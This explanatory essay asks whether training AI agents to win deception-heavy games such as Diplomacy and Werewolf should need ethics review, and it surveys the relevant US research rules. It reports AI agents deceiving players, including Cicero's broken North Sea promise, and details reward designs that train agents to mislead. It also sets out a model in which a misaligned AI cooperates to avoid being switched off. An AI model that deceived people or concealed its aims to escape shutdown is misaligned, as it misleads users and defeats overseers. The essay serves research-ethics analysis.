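# Should training AI agents to win deception-heavy games require prior ethical review?

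## Games that reward lying, and what ethics review is for

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long used games to train and test their systems. Several of the games they now favour, usually Diplomacy, Werewolf, Avalon and poker, reward players for misleading one another. In a deception-heavy game, hiding information or misleading other players is a normal way to win. Some of this research needs human opponents, and some runs entirely on computers. Research on people usually needs approval from an ethics board, a committee that examines a study before it starts. Few people have studied whether a project to train an AI agent (a program that chooses its own moves and messages) for a deception-heavy game should need approval too, and the question remains unsettled. In *The Ethics of AI in Games*, Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) called AI ethics in game research "fairly under-researched"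 and found only a handful of papers, most about other matters such as modelling players' behaviour.

Between August and October 2022, Meta's AI agent Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the researchers did not tell the other players that a machine had joined their particular game until the research was over. Someone in that league may have made an alliance with Cicero, believed a promise and lost territory when Cicero broke it. Diplomacy allows broken promises, so a player has no complaint about the betrayal itself, but may well have one about wrongly taking the ally for a human being. After the league, Meta also had a program that could negotiate with people in plain language and win, which might matter to people who have never played Diplomacy.

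### Three games

In Diplomacy, according to Meta's introduction to the game, seven players each start in control of a European power in 1901. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, and nothing they agree is binding. Then they all issue orders to their units at the same moment. One player's unit can support another's, so everybody needs allies, and whoever controls a majority of the supply centres on the map wins. A false promise helps the player who makes it because the ally who believes it leaves a border unguarded and learns the truth only when the orders appear. Although Bakhtin and colleagues describe the game as "an environment that encourages players to not trust anyone", players need to win some trust to get far.

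Werewolf is a hidden-role game, in which a minority of players secretly belongs to another team and the majority must find them. The werewolves kill the villagers one by one, and after each death the survivors discuss who is guilty and vote on whom to execute. A werewolf cannot play honestly, because a werewolf who admits the role dies in the next vote, whereas a Diplomacy player can at least try to win by keeping every promise. Avalon is also a hidden-role game, but its players vote on whom to send on a series of quests, which the hidden minority tries to sabotage.

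In poker, players bet on cards the others cannot see. A large bet usually goes with a strong hand, so a player with a weak one can bet heavily and win if everyone else folds. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead, describes a hand in which Pluribus, a poker agent from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, got human professionals to fold this way without holding the best cards.

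### Deception, persuasion and bluffing

On a common philosophical definition, to deceive is to cause someone, intentionally, to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Applied to software, the words "intentionally" and "belief" cause trouble, since nobody agrees on whether a program has intentions or beliefs. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, got round this by defining both through behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false. It intends an effect if that effect was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already come about. A signaller S then deceives a target T about a statement when three conditions hold:

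- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes the statement, and the statement is false;
- S does not believe the statement.

Their worked example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If T attacks only when S retreats, a weak S scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. Both types of S then defend, and T does best not to attack, because S is strong nine times in ten. When S is weak, T acts on a false belief that S caused for its own ends and does not share.

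T understands this game perfectly and knows the odds, but is still wrong one time in ten. Similarly, poker players know that bluffs happen and still fold to some of them.

The conditions exclude accidents. A submarine that sends the true position of a minefield does not deceive if noise garbles the message, and neither does a tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in. Ward and colleagues admit that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends. Park and colleagues use a looser test that does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

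Persuasion is different and can be entirely truthful. The economist Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message persuasive if it leads the listener to act differently than they would have on earlier information alone. In a test game against one of its own developers, Cicero, playing France, talked Turkey out of a claim to Tunis by pointing out moves that would help them both, which did not require saying anything false.

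Lying is narrower than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false, intending the listener to believe it. People and software can also deceive with true statements. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which language models played *Hoodwinked*, a text game where one player secretly kills the others. The killer often remarked how sad it was that the victim had died. This was not false, but such remarks made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

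In Sobel's account, a bluff is a deceptive act that the bluffer would not choose if the opponent knew the facts. It need not contain a lie, since a bet states nothing in words. Games make bluffing acceptable because everyone at the table expects it. *The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on the ethics of bluffing, argues that everyday life lacks this shared knowledge, so permission to bluff at cards does not extend to it. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a false statement is not even a lie if the speaker thinks the listener has no good reason to take it as truthful. By that standard, much of the talk in Diplomacy contains no lies, though it can still deceive an ally into leaving a border undefended.

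In-game deception is a lie or bluff that the rules permit and players expect. Study deception is misleading participants about the research itself, such as its purpose or whether an opponent is human. The rules of Diplomacy allow false promises about armies, but a player who accepts those rules has not agreed to be misled about who or what is making the promises.

### What an ethics board does

In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Its members, who include at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, read a study's plan before the study begins. They consider what participants will go through, what the researchers will tell them, and how the risks compare with the knowledge the study might produce.

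The ethics review system owes much to the scandal over a study in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, researchers of the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that set up a national commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report, published for comment by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979), is based on three principles.

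Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous agents and protecting those less able to decide for themselves. In practice, it leads to informed consent. Beneficence means keeping possible harms low and possible benefits high. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. For a trial like Cicero's, a board applying these principles would ask whether the players had agreed to take part in research, whether the knowledge gained would justify spoiling someone's evening or having a machine betray them, and why the research should rely on the members of one hobby site.

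The board or its staff may find that a submitted project is not legally research on people, or that it is a kind of research so low in risk that it can go ahead without full review. A single experienced member may approve some other low-risk studies. The rest go to the full board, which approves them, asks for changes first, or refuses. The board can also halt a study after approving it. Arguments about whether review is too heavy a burden should start from the fact that asking permission often means filling in a form and waiting.

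### Two worries that come apart

People who want review of deception-heavy games usually have one of two harms in mind, and they often conflate them. A study can harm its participants by misleading them about who they are playing, upsetting them or exposing their private messages. It can also harm people who had no part in it, if it produces an agent or a published method that is later used to deceive. This could happen through deliberate misuse or through capability transfer, in which a skill or habit learned in training on one task appears in another. Three designs show that we can infer little about one harm from the presence of the other.

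| Design | Example | Harm to people in the study | Later harm to others from the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software plays software | Language models in *Hoodwinked* | None to opponents, since no person plays | Possible |
| Software plays people who know | Pluribus against poker professionals | Small: bluffs that they expect | Possible |
| Software plays people who do not know | Cicero in the online league | Larger: in-game deception plus study deception | Possible |

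Harm to participants increases down the table. Harm from the capability changes much less, though it may change somewhat, because it depends on what the agent has learned and who gets hold of it. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an agent trained only against copies of itself did superbly in two-player versions of Diplomacy without dialogue, but played badly with several humans because it had not learned what human allies expect. An agent that has been tested on people also comes with evidence that it works on them. But language models learn from human writing before they play any game, and the killers in *Hoodwinked* produced believable alibis in English without practising on human opponents.

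There is also a formal reason to suspect a link between games and more serious settings. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) took a standard signalling game, similar to the war game above, and recast the signaller as an AI system that may or may not share human aims and the target as a person who can switch it off. The system gains 1 point if its behaviour suits its aims and loses 1 if it doesn't. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is switched off. If the person switches off only systems that refuse to help, a system with the wrong aims scores 9 by helping and −9 by refusing, so it helps and goes undetected. This is the same kind of incentive that a poker player has to bluff. Experiments, rather than the mathematics, would have to show whether an agent trained on poker would act on that incentive in the other setting.

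### The alarm and the reply

Park and colleagues posted their survey in August 2023, and the journal *Patterns* published it in May 2024. It includes many examples besides Cicero and Pluribus. AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, sent troops to places it had no plan to attack. A negotiation agent from Meta feigned interest in items so it could later concede them.

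Cicero drew the most criticism, because its developers had described it as "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues found a case in the game transcripts in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection against anyone who invaded it. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The developers had set Cicero to write messages that matched its current planned moves, but it also replanned every time it sent or received a message. Ward and colleagues would not count a promise broken only after replanning as deception, since the agent "believed" it when sending it, but Park and colleagues could count a steady pattern of such promises. They argue that the North Sea case cannot be a change of plan, because the plot with Germany came first. The order of the messages supports them, though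 messages alone do not show which moves Cicero had planned when it wrote to England.

Based on cases like these, they called on regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception by default as high-risk or unacceptable-risk, the top two levels in the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. They also called for oversight of research on capabilities such as deception. They saw no reason to exempt agents that only play games, since what researchers learn in building them can feed into later products and freely available models. They suggested that an ethics board could have considered whether Diplomacy was the right game for studying cooperation, and might have steered Meta towards a collaborative one.

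Several academics responded to the survey in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024), a collection of comments for journalists. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London said that developers had built all these systems to do well where deception helps, so they were "performing as they are supposed to". He held the people who set the goals responsible. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh noted that the rules allow bluffing in poker and backstabbing in Diplomacy, and that human players know they may be deceived. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the survey's case convincing under its own definition of deception, and called the behaviour "entirely unsurprising".

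This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents malfunctioned, but a much weaker one to the call for oversight. Park and colleagues themselves write that deception is "not so surprising" when training selects for it, and if the training environment largely determines whether an agent will deceive, it makes sense to review the choice of environment beforehand. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with nearly the same title, goes further and treats deceptive behaviour as inevitable once a system has enough capability and incentive and outside conditions trigger it. Rovatsos defended game-playing agents on the condition that people who play against an AI know that it, too, can deceive them, but the players in Cicero's league did not know they were facing an AI.

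Rovatsos was less convinced that a capacity to deceive puts human control of AI at risk, provided that developers design their systems rigorously, though he added that at present they do not. That disagreement is about harm outside the game, and so is the proposal that a board should have questioned the choice of Diplomacy. That would have been an unusual request to make of a committee whose job is to protect participants, since most of the people the proposal was meant to protect would never have played in the league.

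## How the agents are trained, and where people come in

An ethics board reviewing one of these projects would need to know what the training rewards and which people the project involves. Both have changed considerably since Cicero, which Meta built using millions of messages between human players. By 2026, researchers could train a language model to play Werewolf without any human players.

### Cicero, 2022

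Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), which had already learned general English from internet text. They then trained it on games from the website webDiplomacy.net. The site supplied 125,261 games, 40,408 of which contained conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in all. For each message, the model received the earlier conversation, the board position and a rating of the sender's skill, and learned to predict what the player had written. During play, the researchers set the skill rating to its highest level so that the model imitated stronger players.

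A model trained only in this way sounds like a Diplomacy player but has no plan. It may propose an attack because people in similar positions often do, whether or not the attack would help. The developers therefore left the decisions to a separate planner and used the language model to put them into words. The planner gave the model an "intent", which was a set of moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model wrote a message asking for that support.

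To teach the model this connection, the researchers needed the intent behind every message in the training games. Nobody had recorded what the players meant, so the researchers trained a second model to infer it. Players who promised support and then attacked could teach this second model to read a promise of support as a sign of attack. The researchers therefore scored each turn by how likely it was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the second model's training data. With this and two other changes, the inferred moves matched hand-labelled messages 97% of the time on a small test, up from 77%.

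The planner began with what people would probably do in a position, given the conversation, and shifted that prediction towards moves that pay. In simplified form, the probability it gave to a move *a* was

P(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose the move, Q(a) is the move's expected score, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose that people in some position hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that the expected score for attacking is exactly λ higher than for holding. The odds of an attack then rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the planner expects one roughly 40% of the time. The expected scores came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training shifts it towards those that earn reward. The program played Diplomacy against itself, without conversation.

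Cicero based each message on an intent, which paired the move it planned to make with a move for the recipient. It chose the recipient's move by picking, from those the player might plausibly make, the one with the highest expected score for Cicero. The message then promoted that move.

Several filters then checked the drafts. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, and another check rejected messages that did not fit the planned move. A further filter addressed the risk that an agent that talks about its real plans will warn its victims. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that Cicero drafted eight messages and predicted how the recipient would play after reading each one. It then calculated the score it could expect from its planned move in each case. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007 points (an average player scores about 0.143), or by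 a factor of 1.1, it discarded the three lowest and sent one of the others at random. Diplomacy experts compared messages that passed this filter with messages that failed it, and when they had a preference, they chose the passing message 62% of the time.

A reviewer would find no reward for false statements in this design. But the last filter ranks messages by what they lead another person to do, and it tends to remove those that would put a victim on guard. The victim may then keep a false belief that helps Cicero.

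Cicero's average score in its 40 league games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Much of its machinery is no longer needed to play the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any off-the-shelf language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Testing one model over 20 games cost between $15 and $250.

### Learning from wins

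Researchers can now apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models playing hidden-role games, including Werewolf and Avalon. In their simplest set-up, the model in training took one seat and fixed language models took the others. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. Its role changed from game to game, so it was sometimes a villager and sometimes a villain.

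A method named group relative policy optimisation turns such rewards into learning. The model plays the same or a comparable starting position several times, and the method compares each game with the rest of the group:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

R is the reward for one game, μ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The result, A, is that game's advantage. Training makes the messages in games with a positive advantage more likely and those in games with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes gradual.

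Suppose a model plays a werewolf eight times from the same deal and wins twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each win has an advantage of +1.73 and each loss an advantage of −0.58. If the model had lost all eight games, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

This method's weakness is that it gives every word in a game the same credit. A werewolf may play badly and still win because the villagers played worse, and training then reinforces the bad play. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network to estimate the advantage word by word. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, used a version of it for Werewolf but still found that poor messages could earn credit from a lucky win. They had another language model check each message and withheld credit from those that failed.

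Zhang and colleagues found that learning from wins alone was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 before ending near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, it finished close to where it began. Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments and watch which policies they pass, gave the best result, at around 0.61 on average.

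Avalon's Assassin was an exception. The Assassin is on the evil side and can still win a lost game by identifying Merlin, the good player who knows who the evil players are. A model that always played this role improved steadily from wins and losses alone. Its messages became shorter, and it often just agreed with the others and focused on the final guess. So even in an evil role, much of what it learned was how to read other players.

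Other researchers have had more success with the plain reward. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, played each deal eight times, as in the example, and rewarded only the result, apart from a penalty for unreadable answers. Their main model's win rate on the three games it trained on rose from 57% to 81%. But they had first trained it to imitate stronger models, using turns from 292 games those models had won. This earlier training may explain why their results differ from Zhang and colleagues', although the two teams also used different games and opponents.

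### Learning to read and to influence

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to reward two skills separately. For the reading reward, the agent states at certain points what roles it believes the other players have, and the game software compares its answers with the actual roles. If it names players 2 and 5 as the werewolves when the werewolves are players 2 and 6, half its suspects are right and it has found half the werewolves, so it scores 0.5. The reward is its average score over the game.

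For the influence reward, the agent records what it is trying to get the others to do, such as vote out a particular player. The software then checks how far the others' later decisions moved in that direction. A villager agent earns reward when others follow it in voting out a werewolf, and a werewolf agent earns reward when villagers suspect one another.

The table lists the eight invented games again, now with the number of villagers, out of four, who voted on the first day as the werewolf intended. The influence reward here is that number divided by four.

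| Game | Result | Advantage from result | Villagers steered | Advantage from influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | +1.73 | 3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | Loss | −0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Loss | −0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Win | +1.73 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 5 | Loss | −0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 6 | Loss | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 7 | Loss | −0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| 8 | Loss | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |

The influence reward reverses the training signal for games 4 and 7. The werewolf won game 4 although it persuaded hardly anyone, and the influence reward now discourages what it said. In game 7 it misled three villagers and lost later for some other reason, and the influence reward encourages it to do so again. The signal is much clearer, but it trains an agent playing the werewolf to mislead villagers.

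Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in One Night Werewolf. The trained agent played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. It chose a player who was not the werewolf and was rewarded when the others voted for that player. This is training to deceive, and it worked better for some models than others. The share of votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7% for the model that learned most and by 2.1% for the one that learned least. For the best learner, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48%.

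A test in Avalon gave more consistent results. The other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained agent, and voted again, which showed the researchers how the message changed their votes. After training, the players voted as the agent wanted more often in all five models, by between 10.6% and 21.3%. But all the voters were language models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to confidence or deception.

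For complete games, the researchers combined the two rewards. Persuasion without good judgement can backfire. When they instructed one untrained model to plan its influence, its win rate on the good side in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12%, while instructions covering both influence and judgement raised it to 34%. The combined training reward also gave credit for useful events, such as voting out an opponent, and deducted points for malformed answers and for illegally revealing hidden information. It did not include winning, which the researchers tracked only as a check, but the win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training.

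### The honest side of the table

They then tested the trained model against nine other language models, with 100 games of nine-player Werewolf against each. It won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B) of games. In every game it played as the honest majority, which had to work out who was lying and get them voted out. A player can do this largely by telling the truth.

These win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the model deceives. They may also be weak evidence of how well it persuades strangers, because it controlled all the players on the good side, so most of the voters who followed its lead were copies of itself. In the Minion and Avalon experiments, the agent had to persuade models that were not in training.

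Training an agent to win a deception-heavy game thus does not always train it to deceive, and He and colleagues give some idea of how the two sides differ. Their agents on the majority side learned to share information and coordinate. In Werewolf, the Seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, disclosed the results 63% of the time after training, up from 35%. On the hidden side, the share of speeches that framed a player the agent knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, while statements the agent knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. The agent had shifted towards accusations that nobody could disprove from the record of the game. Against a model that had played no part in training, the majority side kept its gains, but the hidden side's win rate was 37.5% both before and after training.

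Some projects train both sides at once. In Jiang and colleagues' work, a single model played every role, and the side that won each game received the reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Surviving werewolves had passed themselves off as villagers in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated early. This comparison links concealment to survival but does not show how much of the concealment came from training. Still, rewarding an agent for winning as a werewolf gives it a strong incentive to learn concealment.

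The agent's role and the behaviour that earns reward are more informative to a reviewer than the game's title, and a project plan could state both in a few lines. Even an honest role does not rule out concern, since the same method trained the villagers and the Minion with different targets. Zhang and colleagues call social influence a "dual-use capability", meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, and warn that rewarding persuasion alone may produce influence without truthfulness.

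### The raters and the ethics committee

People judged some of Zhang and colleagues' games but played in none of them. The researchers collected 178 ratings of complete Werewolf games, half from the original model and half from the trained one, without telling the raters which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average overall score rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and the score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, and the difference was not statistically significant in matched pairs of games.

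People may not have given all these ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited human participants, but in one check they left out games in which the werewolves' model overlapped with the "evaluator model family". That would make little sense unless a language model had done some of the rating.

The paper reports that an unnamed "Ethics Committee" found the study exempt and that all human participants gave informed consent. The exemption seems reasonable for people who read finished transcripts with every role revealed. However, the statement appears under the heading of human evaluation and doesn't indicate that the committee considered what the Minion had learned to do.

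### Where people enter a project

Other projects involve people much more heavily. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hired or recruited people at nearly every stage of building the Werewolf agent in *Multi-agent KTO*. Seventeen experienced players supplied 331 games for the dataset, with written reasons for their actions, speeches and votes. The training material also included players' online advice on how a werewolf can impersonate the Seer. Fourteen experts later played against the finished agent, which won 12 of 20 games against all-human teams. These players also had to say which of the others were machines, and they judged the agent correctly only 48.9% of the time.

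Across all these projects, people come into contact with the work at four points:

- Recorded games. The people who wrote Cicero's 12.9 million training messages were talking to allies and enemies, and some of what they wrote was personal. Their main exposure is to a loss of privacy, because language models can sometimes reproduce their training text. WebDiplomacy removed identifying details before handing over the data, and the researchers checked the automatic method against 100 games redacted by hand. Data can also travel: Jiang and colleagues trained their model on the games that Ye and colleagues' experts had recorded for a different project.
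- Opponents. These people face in-game deception, and study deception as well if nobody tells them that a machine is playing. Xu, Yu and colleagues, in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), paid 160 players $10 an hour and warned them in the consent form that the agents might be dishonest. Ye and colleagues' experts had to spot the machines "without any prior knowledge of AI presence".
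- Judges of transcripts. They give up their time and may come across abusive language, but they watch the lies from outside. Zhang and colleagues' raters could see every role and the trained side's private reasoning, so the agents had no way to fool them about who was who.
- Users after release. Anyone who later talks to the model, or to a product built with the same method, may meet its persuasive skill where no rule of a game permits lying. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of an agent that defrauds the person it is talking to. Ye and colleagues planned to release their model for research use only, a condition that is hard to enforce once others have copies. Users never signed up for the study, and nobody will debrief them. In He and colleagues' project, which had no human players or raters, they are the only people in this list whom the trained agent could deceive.

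## When a game study counts as research on people

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, protects only some of the people a game-playing agent may affect. Federal agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it in 2017. It doesn't cover people who meet an agent after its release, because nobody is studying them. It may cover opponents, raters and the players recorded in old game logs, depending on whether the work is research, whether it involves a human subject, whether the rule binds the team's institution, and whether an exemption applies.

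### Training an agent as research

*Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a copy of the rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines research as "a systematic investigation" designed "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes development, testing and evaluation. A team that trains a Werewolf agent and publishes its method easily meets it. A games company that adjusts a computer opponent for its own product and publishes nothing has a better case that this is ordinary product work.

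Some developers argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm does not contribute to general knowledge either. SACHRP, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, gave the head of HHS nonbinding advice on such questions until 2025. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts the argument for an algorithm that will run only on its original dataset, but not for a tool intended for a wider community. The committee compared such a tool to a diagnostic test, which also has to work on people outside the sample, and wanted the same oversight for both. By that reasoning, even the games company might be doing research, since its opponent has to work on new players.

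### Whom the data are about

A living person is a human subject if an investigator conducting research obtains information about them "through intervention or interaction" and then uses or analyses it. They are also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes.

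Putting a research agent into a person's game to see what happens seems to fit the wording about intervention. It changes the person's surroundings, even if nobody on the team sends them a message.

The team can still argue from the words "about whom". A researcher who phones a shop to ask when it closes gets information from a person but not about that person, so the shopkeeper is not a human subject. A team with a Diplomacy agent can likewise claim that it wanted to know how well the agent plays and used the opponents only to test this.

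This argument applies to only some of Cicero's league results, which compare human and machine play. Scores in a game of Diplomacy add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% fixes the average of its six opponents at (100 − 25.8) / 6, or about 12.4%. A team that published only those two numbers could fairly say that it had measured the machine. But Bakhtin and colleagues also placed Cicero in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game, which required them to work out how well each of those people had played.

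The argument gets weaker the more a study focuses on deception. Ye and colleagues asked their expert players which of the others were machines. The players' poor success rate can be called a fact about how human the agent seems, but the researchers learned it by recording what people believed. If Zhang and colleagues had tested their influence reward on human players, they would have recorded how each person meant to vote before sending a message and how the vote changed afterward. It would be hard to say that such data are not about the voter.

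The argument is stronger for people who rate finished transcripts, since their scores mostly describe the games they read. Even so, the ethics committee that looked at Zhang and colleagues' study found it exempt, and under the US rule exempt research is still research with human subjects.

SACHRP considered the argument in a harder case, where researchers scrape pictures of faces from websites to study faces in general. It is unclear whether such pictures are "about" the people in them, and the committee pointed out that researchers could raise the same doubt about laboratory data they collect to establish normal ranges. It did not believe the rule's drafters wanted a separate finding on what information is about, and it saw no benefit that would justify the extra work. The committee was discussing identifiable private information rather than opponents in a game, but opponents look like the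 easier case because the researchers' own software interacts with them directly.

### Software opponents and old logs

When software plays only against software, no living individual takes part, so the definition doesn't apply. People did write the text the language models learned English from, but text that anyone can read online is generally not private information. The Common Rule therefore doesn't cover how Zhang and colleagues trained their Minion. SACHRP acknowledged that much AI research would not count as involving human subjects. Even when a project does go to a review board, the board is not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn.

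If a team starts a study without human participants and later wants to add them, the rule requires a board to approve the new part first, unless it is exempt. But by then the team may have finished training the agent, so the board would review the final test against humans and not the stage where the agent learned to mislead.

Old game logs usually fall outside the rule for another reason. They record real people, but researchers who never deal with those people are studying human subjects only if the information is both private and identifiable. Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public. A secret offer of alliance to one other player seems to qualify, but a message to all the players on an open website may not. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or can readily find out, whose it is. The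 Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) confirms that research on private information that is not identifiable remains outside the rule. The redacted webDiplomacy games used to train Cicero would therefore fall outside it.

Logs with names still attached may qualify for an exemption. The federal agencies that follow the Common Rule share one list of exemptions, which the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.104. Exempt research* reproduces. Researchers may reuse identifiable information without full review if it is publicly available. They may also do so if they record the information without identifiers and neither contact the people nor try to re-identify them. A team that trained an agent on a website's named logs and then had it play the same members might break the condition on contact, since the agent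 would be writing to them.

The players who recorded Werewolf games for Ye and colleagues would be human subjects under the US definition, because the research team interacted with them. Jiang and colleagues later trained on the same games without interacting with the players. If the data they received did not identify anyone, their project would not count as research on people, even though it used the same speeches.

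SACHRP thought these definitions gave people too little protection, and called much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of them. It worried most that someone could combine datasets to identify people whom no single dataset identifies. The rule required agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year of the revision and at least every four years after that. In 2022 the committee called the re-examination overdue. Diplomacy chat seems a plausible case for concern, because friends may recognise a regular player's turns of phrase even with the name removed.

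### Which institutions the rule binds

A study can involve human subjects without needing anyone's permission, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that receives federal money for such research must give a written assurance that it will comply. Most file a form called the Federalwide Assurance with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rule. According to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, 12,533 assurances were active in February 2025.

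University policy applies more broadly. Teachers College, the education school of Columbia University, requires its researchers to submit all human-subjects research to its review board, including studies that turn out to be exempt. For most academics, university policy determines whether they must submit a study. Under a policy like this one, a doctoral student who wants to run an Avalon agent against classmates has to submit the plan whether or not a grant pays for it.

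Until 2026, an American institution could tick a box on its assurance form to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt research on people, whatever the source of the money. Many universities did so, which allowed OHRP to investigate their studies even when HHS hadn't funded them. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) announced a new form, intended partly to reduce paperwork, and HHS confirmed in the next newsletter that the form was in use. The new form doesn't have the box. Institutions may keep the same policy, but OHRP no longer oversees research that is covered only because an institution chose to apply the rule.

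This affects game studies more than most research, because tests like those in *Democratizing Diplomacy* are cheap enough to run without a federal grant. If such a study adds human opponents and something goes wrong, the university's own board may now be the only body required to investigate.

The change also disrupts some state laws, which the Common Rule leaves in force where they give people extra protection. CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, cites Virginia as a state that tied its own protections to the old box. OHRP told one worried commenter that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to talk to their legislatures.

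### Private companies

A company that pays for its own research and makes nothing a federal agency regulates has no duty under the Common Rule. Companies developed several of the best-known agents for deception-heavy games, including Cicero. A company may still hire a commercial ethics board or set up its own committee, and its academic partners or a journal may insist on review. But the company can choose the reviewer and decide what to submit.

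The best-known precedent is an experiment by Facebook, as Meta was then called. For one week in January 2012, it changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, who did not know they were in an experiment, to test whether moods spread through a social network. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Moods did spread, but very slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers with ties to Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014.

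Facebook's experiment looks like research on human subjects under the Common Rule's definitions, since the company manipulated people's surroundings and studied how they reacted. But no federal agency had conducted or supported it. Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only results, not data on identifiable people. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern. Its editor regretted that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule. Facebook announced an internal review process that autumn.

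A company could divide a game study in the same way. Its staff would run the agent on a gaming site and keep the player data, while university researchers helped design the experiment and write it up from summary figures. The university's review board might then find, as Cornell's did, that those researchers were not engaged in research on human subjects. This could happen even if nobody meant to evade review.

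Some states regulate research that the federal regulations don't cover. A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds the research. Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued in 2014 that Facebook's experiment had broken this law. Their argument would also apply to a company that entered an undeclared agent in an online league, at least for players in Maryland. Companies can reply that research run from another state does not take place in Maryland just because a player lives there.

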